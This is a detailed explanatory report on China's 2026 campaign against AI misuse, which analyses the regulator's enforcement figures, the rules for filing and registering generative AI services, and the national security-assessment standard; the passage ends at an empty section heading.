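# China's 2026 campaign against AI misuse and its action on 14,000 AI products

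## What did China's internet regulator announce in July 2026?

On 6 July 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, reported that it and its local offices had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the country's rules. They included websites, apps and AI agents. The CAC counts chatbots and characters that users build on a host platform as AI agents. The figure covered the first phase of a national campaign, "Clear and Bright: Rectifying Disorder in AI Applications", which the CAC had launched on 30 April. A second phase, aimed mainly at harmful AI-made content, followed over the summer.

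Xinhua, the state news agency, reprinted the full statement from the CAC's website as *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). The statement also reports that over the same period, officials and platforms cleared more than 6 million pieces of unlawful or rule-breaking content, took action against more than 26,000 accounts, and delisted over 1,300 AI goods and nine open-source datasets. "Dealt with" translates *chuzhi*, the CAC's general word for any enforcement step, so the 14,000 products were not necessarily all banned. Most of the statement describes what five provincial-level offices and a few large companies did during the campaign, and it does not identify any of the 14,000 products.

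### The regulator and its two names

The CAC began in 2011 as the State Internet Information Office. It was initially part of the State Council Information Office, the government's press office, according to Tech Policy Press' *How China Governs Its Internet and Plans to Export Its Model*. In 2014 it took its present English name and became the central regulator of the Chinese internet. The Diplomat's *In a League of Its Own* (2023) explains that a decision by the State Council, China's cabinet, gave the CAC its authority over online content, and the Cybersecurity Law later consolidated that authority. The CAC also directs several technical bodies, including the registry for Chinese domain names, the national computer emergency response team and the committee that writes cybersecurity standards.

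The CAC can move fast against very large companies. In July 2021, two days after the ride-hailing company DiDi raised $4.4 billion in New York, the CAC put it under the agency's first cybersecurity review and stopped it from registering new users during the review. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China’s Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) uses the case to introduce an agency that outsiders still understand poorly.

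The CAC is both a state regulator and an office of the Chinese Communist Party. It is the executive arm of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Party body chaired by Xi Jinping. Lingua Sinica's *Cyberspace Administration of China* notes that the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's Central Propaganda Department. The CAC issued the July statement in Chinese as 中央网信办, short for the office of the Party commission. Official reports in English call it the Cyberspace Administration of China, a name that doesn't show its Party role. The dual role has some bearing on what the campaign covers, since the 2026 list of offences includes both missing security assessments and disrespectful remakes of classic novels.

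The CAC also sends orders through Party bodies. Sinocism's *Notice on Launching the "Clear and Bright"* (2026) is a translation of the CAC's instructions for a different campaign that year. The instructions are addressed to the cyberspace offices of the Party committees in every province, autonomous region and directly administered municipality, and in the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state organisation that runs farms, towns and companies in Xinjiang. DigiChina's *Notice on Conducting the ‘Clear 2022 Comprehensive Governance of Algorithms’ Special Action* (2022) has the same addressees.

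Each of these offices is responsible for the platforms based in its territory, so much of the work falls to a few places with large technology industries. The July statement covers five offices, those of Beijing, Shanghai, Zhejiang, Jiangsu and Guangdong. Beijing's office had a batch of AI apps and accounts taken down. Shanghai's wrote separate requirements for different types of platform, while Zhejiang's told companies to improve how their systems judge meaning and to retest them often. The CAC sets the list of problems and the schedule but leaves a fair amount of the method to the local offices.

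### What a Clear and Bright campaign is

Clear and Bright (*Qinglang* in Chinese) is the CAC's series of enforcement campaigns, each targeting a named online problem for a limited time. China Daily (2025) described it as an annual initiative of recent years meant to make the internet cleaner and safer. One campaign in 2022 dealt with the algorithms that platforms use. The 2026 series includes a two-month campaign against malicious hype about companies, which Sinocism translated.

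On 20 July 2026, while the AI campaign was still running, the CAC started another on the protection of minors, also lasting four months and split into two phases. According to Xinhua's *中央网信办开展“清朗·未成年人网络保护”专项行动* (2026), its first targets included "poison animation", videos in which people use AI to make well-known cartoon characters violent or frightening. The AI campaign also covers harm to minors, so an inspector who finds such a video in August could act on it under either campaign.

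The series had already covered AI in 2025. China Daily reported that February that the CAC would make AI misuse a central focus of its plan for the year, and on 30 April the CAC opened a three-month campaign against the abuse of AI technology. *China Launches Special Campaign* (Wininger, 2025) summarised the campaign's two phases. The first dealt with the governance of AI technology "at the source", a phrase used again in 2026. The 2026 campaign also began on 30 April and was scheduled to run for four months.

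### The launch on 30 April 2026

The fullest English version of the launch notice is GMTEight's *The Cyberspace Administration of China deploys the special action*, a rough translation of the CAC's WeChat post. The CAC said the campaign aimed to standardise AI services and applications, promote the "healthy and orderly" development of the industry, and protect citizens' lawful rights. It planned a four-month campaign in two parts.

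The first phase dealt with "typical violations in AI application services". The CAC wanted inspectors to check whether the operator had completed the required paperwork, what data the model was trained on, how well the platform filtered its output, and whether it labeled that output as AI-made. The second phase dealt with "disorder" in AI information, meaning the videos, posts and images that people make with these tools and the accounts that spread them. For this phase, the CAC promised to penalize offending accounts, the platforms that host them, and the agencies (known in China as multi-channel networks) that manage online performers. The order makes sense, since a service that filters and labels its output properly should leave less to clean up later.

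The CAC also instructed local offices to make platforms inspect themselves against the list, find and close loopholes, and build controls that would outlast the campaign. So from the start, it expected the companies under inspection to do much of the searching themselves.

Xinhua's official English report, *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026), opens with disinformation and malicious content and doesn't mention the checks on AI models until its fourth paragraph. Anyone who relied on it would have expected a campaign about fake videos, and might have been puzzled in July when the first big number was about products. In the trade press, MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026) gave the two phases in the right order, as did a short Reuters dispatch by Chen and Cash on the day of the launch.

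There is no good evidence that the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, helped to organise the campaign. The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026), which credited Reuters for the news, described the campaign as coordinated with the ministry "and other agencies". But Chen and Cash mention only the cyberspace regulator, as does the launch notice. Neither the July statement nor the September report on the second phase mentions the ministry. The closest thing to this in any of these sources is a mechanism that Guangdong's office set up to coordinate several departments within the province. The mix-up may come from a separate plan on personal information, which the CAC and the police and industry ministries published jointly in April 2026, as The Next Web itself reported. Police may well have handled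 individual cases, because some of the conduct on the CAC's list is criminal.

The Next Web based its list of targets on earlier campaigns and recent rules, saying the campaign "is expected to" cover certain categories. Much of this forecast was correct, as the notice includes missing filings, impersonation, networks of fake accounts and the misuse of training data. Fraud, which came first in the forecast, has no heading of its own in the notice and appears mainly under impersonation. The forecast left out data poisoning, the security of open-source models and the defence of classic literature, which are among the more distinctive parts of the 2026 list.

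### The fourteen problem types

That list has fourteen entries, seven for each phase. The CAC's reporting centre published a shorter version in June, when it opened a channel for complaints from the public. The names below follow Xinhua's *中央网信办举报中心开设“涉AI应用乱象举报专区”* (2026), and the explanations draw on the longer launch notice.

The first group covers violations by AI services:

1. Failure to file or register a large model. A company offers a generative AI service to the public without the filing, which includes a security assessment, or the lighter registration for services that call a model someone else has already filed.
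2. Weak safety and filtering on AI platforms. The model has poor guardrails, so it produces unlawful or harmful material or links to it. The CAC also put "deviations in value orientation" under this heading, which means that a model can count as unsafe because of the values its answers express.
3. Unsafe training data. Developers train a model on harmful material, on data from improper sources, or on text, images, audio and video that they had no permission to use. Thin coverage and a shortage of good-quality text count too.
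4. Data poisoning. Someone plants false or harmful material where an AI system will learn from it or retrieve it. One method is malicious generative engine optimization (GEO), the shaping of web content so that AI systems mention or recommend a client. The heading extends to people who sell tutorials and tools for this, and to AI services that do not cross-check the sources they cite.
5. Poor labelling of AI-made content. The visible label is missing, badly placed or too faint, or the file lacks the embedded label that software can read. Guides and services for stripping labels off are also violations.
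6. Use of AI for unlawful activity. Examples in the notice include hacking, face-swapping and voice-cloning without permission, digital humans that give financial or medical advice, and agents that steal users' data or account keys.
7. Lax management of open-source models. A site that hosts models and datasets does not verify who uploads them, does not screen what they upload, or is slow to act on high-risk files.

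The second group covers AI-made content and the people who spread it:

1. "Magic edits" of classics, and "digital swill". People use AI to put vulgar or violent scenes into classic novels and films, or to make historical figures ridiculous. Digital swill is low-grade filler; Xinhua's English report defined it as material with "muddled logic, harmful values, and distorted cultural narratives".
2. False information. This runs from invented disasters and rumours about public policy to fake announcements in the name of Party or government bodies, and includes unscientific claims about medicine, law, finance or education.
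3. Impersonation. Someone borrows a public figure's face or voice to deceive people or make money, produces intimate images of them, or misuses AI to "resurrect" the dead.
4. Violent, vulgar and similar content. The notice mentions cruelty, horror, sexualised images of women and suggestive fiction.
5. Harm to minors. AI-made material mocks or bullies children, shows them pregnant or fighting, or uses cartoon characters to bring violence to a young audience.
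6. AI-run accounts for "water armies", the Chinese term for groups of paid commenters. Software registers accounts in bulk, posts and replies as a person would, inflates traffic figures and manufactures trending topics.
7. Rule-breaking AI products and apps. Among these are counterfeits of known AI services, adult chat, "one-click undressing" tools and AI fortune-telling, along with courses that promote them.

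Some of the fourteen types are much easier for an inspector to apply than others. An inspector can check the record to see whether a company has filed its model, but deciding whether a video has empty values or a distorted view of culture depends on taste and politics, and two officials could reasonably disagree. In the launch notice, the CAC named a specific regulation for only two types, the missing filings and the missing labels. Other Chinese rules cover many of the remaining twelve, so the lack of a named regulation does not make them lawful. But a developer who read only the notice would know fairly exactly how to comply on two points and would have to guess at some of the rest.

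The phases overlap in what they cover. The last entry in the content group concerns products, so the CAC could keep acting against apps after the first phase ended. The public could complain about all fourteen types from June, before the second phase began. The phases set the order in which officials concentrated their effort, but deepfakes were unacceptable throughout.

In the July statement the CAC named four problems as the focus of the first phase:

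- failure to file or register a large model
- weak safety and filtering on AI platforms
- data poisoning
- poor labelling of AI-made content

All four problems come from the first group, and the Chinese wording marks them as examples. The three left out also received some attention. Zhejiang's office worked on the security of training data, and the nine delisted datasets were open source. On unlawful activity, the CAC credited MiniMax, a Shanghai AI company, with blocking people who tried to use its systems to write viruses and phishing software. The CAC did not break down the 14,000 products by type of problem, so the four it named show where it wanted attention but are weak evidence of what inspectors mostly found.

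### Timeline, April to September 2026

- 10 April: The CAC publishes interim measures on chatbots, companions and other AI services that imitate human personality. The Next Web gave 15 July as the date on which they take effect, which fell just after the first-phase report.
- 30 April: The CAC launches the campaign, with four months to run.
- 12 June: The CAC's reporting centre announces its channel for public complaints about AI, which takes reports on all fourteen problem types.
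- 6 July: The CAC reports the first-phase totals, including the 14,000 products, and gives the second phase as its next step without a starting date.
- 20 July: The separate campaign on the protection of minors begins.
- End of August: The four months that the CAC set in April run out.
- 2 September: The CAC reports on the second phase. According to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), officials and platforms had by then cleared more than 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. The CAC announces no third phase. It promises to take stock of the results, to watch for new risks in AI-made content and to keep acting against misuse.

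## What do the 14,000 products and the other figures count?

The CAC used three verbs for its five first-phase totals. Officials and platforms "dealt with" (*chuzhi*) the AI products and the accounts, "cleared" (*qingli*) the content, and "delisted" (*xiajia*) the AI goods and the open-source datasets (training material that developers can download).

Goods and products are separate categories here. A good (*shangpin*) is something for sale, most likely a listing in an online shop, while a product (*chanpin*) is a website, app or agent that people use. The two are easy to confuse in English. MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026) reports 14,000 "illegal artificial intelligence products" in one sentence and 1,300 "noncompliant AI products" in the next, so a reader could mistake the smaller number for part of the larger one.

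### "Dealt with" and "removed"

Delisting, which removes something from the place that offers it, is only one of the steps that *chuzhi* can cover. The CAC didn't define the word in July, but its report on the second phase, which Xinhua reprinted, gives a fair idea of the range. One case concerns AI agents on four platforms whose cover images, profiles and dialogue contained pornographic material. The CAC says that if those responsible refuse to correct the problem, officials can issue a warning, impose a fine, delist the product or close it.

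A warning and a fine both leave the product online. These penalties are for people who refuse to fix the problem, so someone who fixes it promptly may get none of them. The CAC doesn't say whether its total includes products that were fixed. It may well include them, because the CAC presents corrections as results of the campaign. For instance, it credited Guangdong's office with pressing the operators of several apps, one by one, to correct violations.

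Much of the reporting outside China missed this distinction. MLex used "removes" in its headline and wrote that the 26,000 accounts "were shut down". *Chinas Internetaufsicht zieht Bilanz der KI-Kampagne* (Wang, 2026), a report on the German-language site of the Chinese state portal China.org.cn, made the same error, describing the products as "entfernt" (removed) and the accounts as "gesperrt" (blocked).

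The 2025 campaign had already used the same vocabulary, and its English translations varied. Digital Policy Alert's *Central Cyberspace Affairs Office reports first phase results* described that year's products as "removed", and The Next Web wrote that the authorities had "taken down" the same products. Other translations were more careful. MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025) uses "processed", and Xinhua's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025) uses the literal "dealt with" in its title. Xinhua used that phrase again for the websites and apps of the second phase in *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026).

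The wording about accounts is just as loose. In September the CAC switched to a stronger verb, *chachu* ("investigate and penalise"). But it wrote only that the individual accounts it listed as examples had been dealt with according to the law and the platform's user agreement, which could mean a permanent ban or a week's suspension from posting.

### What the CAC did not publish

The CAC didn't give the offences or say how many of the 14,000 were websites, apps or agents. They could be mostly unlicensed chatbot companies, apps with a missing label, or lewd characters that teenagers built on hobby sites, and the figure would mean something very different in each case.

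When the CAC gave some names in September, it replaced most of the characters with asterisks, so the four platforms in the pornography case appear in forms such as "N\*\*t". The July statement names companies only for tightening their controls, which has caused at least one misunderstanding. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China's investigation into AI application* (2026) describes the totals as results of an investigation "involving Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu, Xiyu, and DeepSeek". (Xiyu is the Chinese name of MiniMax.) The CAC didn't accuse any of these five companies of a violation.

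The CAC also didn't say how many products the inspectors and platforms checked, so readers can't calculate what share broke the rules. It didn't report how many operators objected to a decision or how many products were restored after a review, so the total could include many mistaken takedowns or hardly any.

The categories may also overlap. If a platform deletes an agent, closes its creator's account and removes fifty offensive images the agent made, it could plausibly report one product, one account and fifty pieces of content. So it's safer to read each total separately than to add them together.

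### The totals beside those of 2025

The natural comparison is with the first phase of the 2025 campaign against the abuse of AI technology. Jiang (2025), in *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products*, reports totals of more than 3,500 "violations involving" AI products, 960,000 pieces of content and 3,700 accounts. Xinhua instead counts 3,500 products. The two counts would differ if one app broke several rules, but Xinhua's reading matches how the CAC counted in 2026.

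Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026) gives new totals for the second phase of the 2026 campaign, then repeats the first-phase totals as a separate count.

| | 2025, first phase | 2026, first phase | 2026, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the CAC's report | 20 June 2025 | 6 July 2026 | 2 September 2026 |
| Products dealt with | 3,500 | 14,000 | 2,400 |
| What the CAC named as products | mini-programs, apps, agents | websites, apps, agents | websites, apps |
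| Pieces of content cleared | 960,000 | 6 million | 5.61 million |
| Accounts acted against | 3,700 | 26,000 | 49,000 |
| AI goods delisted | no total | 1,300 | no total |
| Open-source datasets delisted | no total | 9 | no total |

Apart from the nine datasets, every figure is a minimum, since the CAC puts "more than" before each.

The 5.61 million pieces of content cover only the campaign's second phase. Officials and platforms had already cleared more than 6 million pieces by early July, so the total for the whole campaign must be higher. The product figures also suggest that the totals cover only one phase. The scope is easy to misread because the CAC introduced the second-phase totals as cumulative, and Xinhua's English report describes them as part of the nationwide campaign without mentioning a phase. If the two phases don't overlap, the whole campaign comes to at least 11.6 million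 pieces of content, 75,000 accounts and 16,400 products.

There don't seem to be matching totals for the second phase of 2025. The Next Web, looking back in spring 2026, gave only the first-phase figures. Similarly, *对市十六届人大四次会议第0462号代表建议的答复* (2026), a reply from the Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation to a member of the local people's congress, gives figures for "2025" that match those the city announced in June 2025, before the second phase. So the only fair comparison between 2025 and 2026 is between their first phases.

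On that comparison, the 2026 campaign dealt with four times as many products, cleared about six times as much content and acted against seven times as many accounts. Part of the increase is due to the longer period between the launch on 30 April and the report, which was 51 days in 2025 and 67 days in 2026. The daily rate tripled for products, from roughly 70 to 210, and rose nearly fivefold for content and a little over fivefold for accounts.

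These rates are rough, because the CAC doesn't publish a report on the day it stops counting. Shanghai's office, for example, gave first-phase figures for only 45 days, from 13 May to 26 June 2026. If the national count covered the same days, the rate would be about 310 products a day.

The drop from 14,000 products to 2,400 in the second phase is probably weak evidence of how many bad products remained. The second phase focused mainly on content and the people who spread it, which also fits the near doubling in accounts. The CAC may also have changed what it counted. In July it listed "websites, apps, AI agents and other AI products", and in September "websites, apps and so on". "And so on" may still include agents. If it doesn't, the two totals measure different things, and the Shanghai figures give some reason to think that agents make up most of the larger total.

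### Shanghai and the typical "product"

In June 2025 TechNode reported that, in Shanghai's part of that year's campaign, platforms including Xiaohongshu, Bilibili and PDD had removed more than 820,000 posts, penalised over 1,400 accounts and taken down about 2,700 AI agents since late April. KrASIA's *Shanghai cracks down on AI misuse* describes these as the results of the completed first phase, so they cover the same phase as the national totals the CAC published about a week later. According to the market regulator's reply, the figures came from 15 large platforms.

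MLex's *China's financial hub details AI cleanup under Beijing's enforcement drive* (2026) reported the equivalent figures for 2026, this time from 17 platforms. The last column of the table below gives Shanghai's figure as a percentage of the national one.

| First phase | Shanghai | All of China | Shanghai as % of national |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025: agents (Shanghai), all products (China) | 2,700 | 3,500 | 77% |
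| 2025: pieces of content | 820,000 | 960,000 | 85% |
| 2025: accounts | 1,400 | 3,700 | 38% |
| 2026: agents (Shanghai), all products (China) | 14,000 | 14,000 | about 100% |
| 2026: pieces of content | 4.87 million | 6 million | 81% |
| 2026: accounts | 18,000 | 26,000 | 69% |

Taken at face value, this means nearly all of the 14,000 products were agents on 17 platforms in one city. The CAC's figure, "more than 14,000", presumably means fewer than 15,000. If it includes all of Shanghai's agents, the websites, apps and agents in the rest of the country total fewer than 1,000. The same subtraction for 2025 leaves about 800. On this reading, Shanghai's platforms account for almost all of the fourfold increase, and the total for the rest of China hardly changed.

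There is good reason not to take the figures at face value. Beijing, Guangdong and Zhejiang are home to many of China's largest internet companies, and it would be strange if they and the remaining provinces together had cleared only a million or two pieces of content while Shanghai cleared almost five million. Local offices also seem to count differently. Jiang reports that in 2025 platforms in Zhejiang "intercepted and cleared" 25.5 million pieces of information and queries, more than 26 times the national total for content. Zhejiang's figure evidently includes questions that a chatbot refused to answer, and the CAC must have left most of these out. Shanghai's content figures also include blocked material, so its 81% and 85% may well be too high.

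I wouldn't put much weight on the content rows, then, but the agent figures are better evidence. Blocking a query and deleting a post are very different events, and an office might or might not count them together. An agent is a single thing with its own page, so taking it offline clearly counts as "dealing with" an AI product. The CAC named agents as a product type in both years, and Shanghai's periods fall inside the national ones. The CAC may have counted only products that officials handled themselves, not those that platforms removed, in which case the match at 14,000 is a coincidence. But it seems more likely that Shanghai's agents are in the national total and make up most of it.

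Other figures also suggest that the 14,000 products were not all separate companies or apps. By June 2025 Shanghai's regulator had penalised three generative AI services for failing to register, according to TechNode, while the city's platforms had taken down 2,700 agents. Xinhua's *Over 700 generative AI large model products complete filing in China* (2025) reported that a little over 700 generative AI products had completed their filing nationwide by the end of 2025. Unfiled services would add to that total, but it's hard to see how they would bring it to 14,000.

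So the typical "product" was probably a character or chatbot that a user had built on somebody else's platform, rather than an app in an app store. A user can often make one in a few minutes by writing a description and choosing a picture. Removing it is closer to deleting a post than to shutting down a business, and its maker can try again the same day.

According to the market regulator's reply, Shanghai's platforms took the 2025 agents offline (*xiaxian*), a more definite word than *chuzhi*. MLex describes the 2026 agents in the same way. If these agents make up most of the national total, most of the 14,000 products were removed. "Removed" is still a bad translation of *chuzhi* because the CAC did not claim it, but it may be fairly close to what happened.

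### Why the totals rose

The increase since 2025 may be because more products broke the rules, officials and platforms searched harder, or the CAC counted more kinds of thing.

The market did grow. China Daily's *Nation's AI products expand onto global stage* (2025) reported that 346 generative AI services had been registered with the CAC by March 2025, so the total roughly doubled in the nine months to December. If it kept growing at that pace until the 2026 campaign began, it would have been between two and three times as large as a year earlier. That is less than a fourfold rise in products, and much less than the increases in content and accounts. But registered services may be a poor guide to the number of user-built agents, which the CAC hasn't published and which could easily have grown much faster.

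There is better evidence that regulators increased their enforcement effort. In February 2026, between the two campaigns, they announced a separate action against unlabelled AI-made content. TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026) reports penalties for 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 pieces of content. The action covered over three times as many accounts as the entire first phase of 2025, and more than half as much content, so enforcement had already picked up before the new campaign started. Public complaints may also have helped. In 2025 Beijing's office opened a channel for reports of AI abuse and, according to Jiang, had handled 26 of them by late June. The CAC hasn't said how many complaints its national channel received in 2026.

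In Shanghai, the number of platforms rose only from 15 to 17, but the average number of agents each took down rose from about 180 to over 800. Either the platforms had far more bad agents or they looked much harder for them, and quite possibly both.

The evidence that the CAC counted more broadly in 2026 is weaker, at least for products. That year, its list of examples included websites instead of mini-programs, the small apps that run inside a larger one such as WeChat. This might be only a change of wording, as Xinhua's description of the 2025 products already included "web applications". AI goods and datasets are counted separately in the 2026 totals, so they don't add to the product figure. Some of the offences were also already on Shanghai's 2025 list, including unregistered services, one-click undressing tools and unauthorised cloning of faces and voices.

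The rules did become stricter in one respect. China's labelling requirements for AI-made content took effect in September 2025, after that year's campaign had ended. In spring 2025 the CAC was still urging platforms to prepare for them, but by spring 2026 a missing label broke the rules. This could have added substantially to the content and account totals. It probably had less effect on the number of agents that Shanghai's platforms removed, though we can't be sure without a breakdown by offence.

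I think the rise in products came mostly from platforms in Shanghai taking down many more agents, and little from a change in the CAC's definition. We can't tell from the totals how much of the increase came from platforms searching harder. If a platform checked 100,000 agents in 2025 and removed 1,000, then checked 500,000 in 2026 and removed 5,000, its total would have risen fivefold while the share of bad agents stayed at 1%. If it had checked 100,000 both times, the same totals would mean that bad agents had become five times as common.

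## When must an AI service be filed or registered in China?

A company has to file or register a generative AI service if it offers the service to the public in mainland China and the service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity", meaning it can shape what people think or bring them together to act. A company with its own model must file, while one that calls a model someone else has already filed only has to register. Failing to file or register as required is the first offence on the CAC's list for the 2026 campaign. In the launch notice, which GMTEight translated, the CAC limited this offence to services that hadn't met their duty under the 2023 rules. It can be hard to tell which services have that duty.

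### Who the 2023 Interim Measures cover

The duty to file or register comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The CAC and six other government bodies, including the police and education ministries, issued them in July 2023, and they took effect that August. Under Article 2 of the Chinese text, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), they apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. This includes foreign companies with users there. The official Q&A on the Measures, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, defines generative AI as models that can generate such content. The Measures don't cover software that only sorts or ranks things, though other rules may.

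Article 2 also exempts companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A bank can build a chatbot for its own staff without filing anything, but if it puts the same chatbot on its public website, the Measures apply. The draft of April 2023 had no such exemption. *平衡与发展：《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式发布* (Duan, Cai and Jin, 2023), an analysis for the law firm Han Kun, credits public comments for the change. Duan, Cai and Jin expected the exemption to lighten the burden on model developers at the research stage and reassure firms that wanted to use AI internally.

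Creative work is less clear. Under Article 2, any separate state rules on using generative AI for news publishing, film-making or literature take priority. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), a later overview from the same firm, lists these activities as outside the Measures. That seems to go further than Article 2, because the Measures still apply where no separate rules exist. A film studio offering a public script-writing bot would be unwise to rely on the overview's reading.

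Under Article 17 of the Measures, providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms only if their services have public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity. Xie and Zhao (2023) quote the article in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*.

The CAC and the Ministry of Public Security defined the phrase in 2018, before there were public chatbots, in provisions on security assessments. Their list covers forums, blogs, chat rooms, group chats, public accounts, short video, live streaming, information sharing, mini-programs, and any other service that gives the public a channel for expression or can mobilise people to do something specific. They had in mind places where people talk to one another. A chatbot fits the definition awkwardly because it usually talks to one person at a time, but it can give millions of people the same answer about a protest or a bank run, and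 regulators treat general-purpose chatbots as covered. The developer of a tool that only removes the background from photos has a decent argument for being exempt, but it would still be sensible to ask the local cyberspace office first, because the 2018 list is broad, especially its last item.

### Algorithm filing, model filing and registration

China has three procedures with confusingly similar names. The oldest is algorithm filing, which the CAC and other agencies introduced in 2022 for recommendation algorithms, the software that selects what appears next in a person's feed. In January 2023, new rules extended it to "deep synthesis", an official term for technology such as face-swapping and voice generation. The other two, filing and registration, apply to generative AI services. The table draws mainly on Guangzhou's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for companies on the website of the city's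 industry and information technology bureau.

| | Algorithm filing | Filing (own model) | Registration (someone else's filed model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to apply | the CAC's online algorithm system | provincial cyberspace office, which passes the case to the CAC | local cyberspace office |
| Main documents | signed commitment, account of the company's safety arrangements, algorithm self-assessment, text for publication | application form, security assessment report, service agreement, privacy policy, data-annotation rules, blocked keywords, test questions | as for filing, without the security assessment report |
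| What the public sees | filing number, how the algorithm works and what it is for | model name and filing number | model name and launch number |

A provider has ten working days after launch to file an algorithm, but it must complete the filing of a generative AI service before launch.

To file, a company first reports to its provincial office and collects a form. It then assesses its own model, writes up the results and gives the office access to the system. The Guangzhou guide calls for two sets of test accounts, one with the company's extra moderation switched on and one with it off, so officials can see both what a customer would see and what the model produces on its own. If the provincial office is satisfied with the documents and its own technical tests, it sends the case to the CAC, which reviews both again. A company that fails at the provincial stage can fix the model and resubmit,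 but one that fails at the national stage has to start over.

In Beijing, filing took about two months on average by February 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The city credited one-on-one guidance for companies with shortening the wait. Two months is tolerable for a large firm but long for a start-up whose competitors release a new model every few weeks.

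Official accounts differ on who decides registrations. The Guangzhou guide describes a single route for filing and registration, in which the CAC makes the final decision on both. But the CAC's latest notice on the subject, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), assigns registration to local offices. The notice is probably the better guide to current practice because it is recent and the CAC runs the system.

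The CAC and the local offices publish notices of newly approved services. A company whose service is already online must also show which filed or registered service it uses, with the model's name and number, in a prominent place or on the product's details page. This helps both users and app stores. Xinhua reported that during the first phase, Huawei added a special check on AI filings and labels to its app store's review process.

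The legal basis for these procedures is weaker than their routine use suggests. Article 17 of the 2023 Measures mentions a security assessment and algorithm filing, but not a separate filing for models, or registration. Xie and Zhao, writing as the Measures took effect, analysed the article as a rule about algorithm filing and assessments. By 2026, Xie, Ren and Zhou were summarising the same Measures as requiring "filing or registration". The two procedures developed in practice while the text stayed the same, so someone who read only the 2023 Measures wouldn't learn that registration exists.

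Lawyers also disagree about what a filing is. The Chinese word, *bei'an*, means putting something on record, which sounds like a notification. Liu (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, finds that the legal nature of algorithm filing is disputed and the limits of what companies must submit are unclear. Liu would treat it as a factual record rather than a decision about anyone's rights. That view is easier to defend for algorithm filing, which comes after launch, than for model filing, which officials can refuse, preventing the company from opening to the public. The distinction matters because the Interim Measures are ministry rules, and China's Administrative Licensing Law doesn't let ministries create licences through their own rules. However, a company that wants to launch a chatbot is unlikely to sue the CAC over this.

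### What the security assessment tests

AI services are currently assessed against GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard in force since 1 November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English translation of the standard by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. The "T" marks a recommended standard, so it isn't binding in the way a regulation is. But it is meant to support filing and registration, and a company that ignored it would have trouble getting a filing or registration number.

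The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including inciting subversion, harming the national image, terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine concern discrimination, five are commercial offences such as leaking trade secrets, and seven are harms to individuals, such as invasion of privacy. The last two are gross inaccuracy and unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine and finance.

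Testing begins with the training data. Before collecting from a source, such as a website, a data supplier or an open dataset, the developer takes a random sample. If more than 5% of the sample contains illegal or "unhealthy" material, the developer may not collect from that source. After collection, the developer takes a second sample, which must meet the same limit, then filters all the data and tests what is left.

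Next the company builds a list of keywords and three banks of test questions. The general bank covers all 31 risks. The second contains questions the model should refuse, and the third contains questions on sensitive subjects that it should answer. The company must update the keywords at least weekly and the questions at least monthly.

| What the company checks | Minimum size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
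| Each data source, before and after collection | random sample | no more than 5% illegal or unhealthy |
| Filtered training data, by hand | 4,000 items per type of data | 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Keyword list | 10,000 keywords | none |
| General question bank | 2,000 questions | none |
| Model's answers, by hand | 1,000 questions from the general bank | 90% acceptable |
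| Model's answers, by software | 1,000 questions from the general bank | 90% acceptable |
| Questions to refuse | bank of 500, sample of 300 | at least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | bank of 500, sample of 300 | no more than 5% refused |

The keyword list must have at least 200 entries for each of the eight political and public-order risks and at least 100 for each type of discrimination. These minimums total only 2,500, so the company chooses most of the entries itself.

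The 90% pass mark applies to the model alone, because the standard defines a model's output as what it produces before any other processing. A model could give 100 bad answers in 1,000 and still pass, but the service can block bad answers before they reach users. Companies must also screen what users type, suspend people who keep entering forbidden material, and employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service. A model that runs on a phone must have its own keyword filter and keep safety logs that it can upload once the phone is online.

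The third question bank is meant to stop companies passing by refusing everything. It covers China's political system, beliefs, culture, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", along with gender, age, occupation and health. A chatbot that changed the subject whenever Chinese history came up would fail. Specialised models are allowed exceptions. A cooking assistant, for example, doesn't have to answer questions about the political system, but the company must move those questions to the other bank and show that the assistant refuses them.

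One weakness is that companies write their own test questions. The standard sets the number of questions and their topics but not their difficulty, so a company could score much better by writing 2,000 easy questions instead of 2,000 hard ones. Officials can partly guard against this because they receive the questions with the application and run their own tests. CSET's translators also think it is unclear how far officials can enforce the standard's stricter parts, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete and how quickly they replace their models.

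The standard also helps to explain the second offence on the CAC's list, weak safety and filtering. That offence covers faults in the model itself, which the 90% test roughly measures, and faults in the guardrails and filters around it. A service with a valid filing can therefore still commit it. The assessment shows how a model behaved on a sample of questions at the time, and users will ask others. Companies may also let their filters weaken once they have their filing number.

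### How many services have filed or registered

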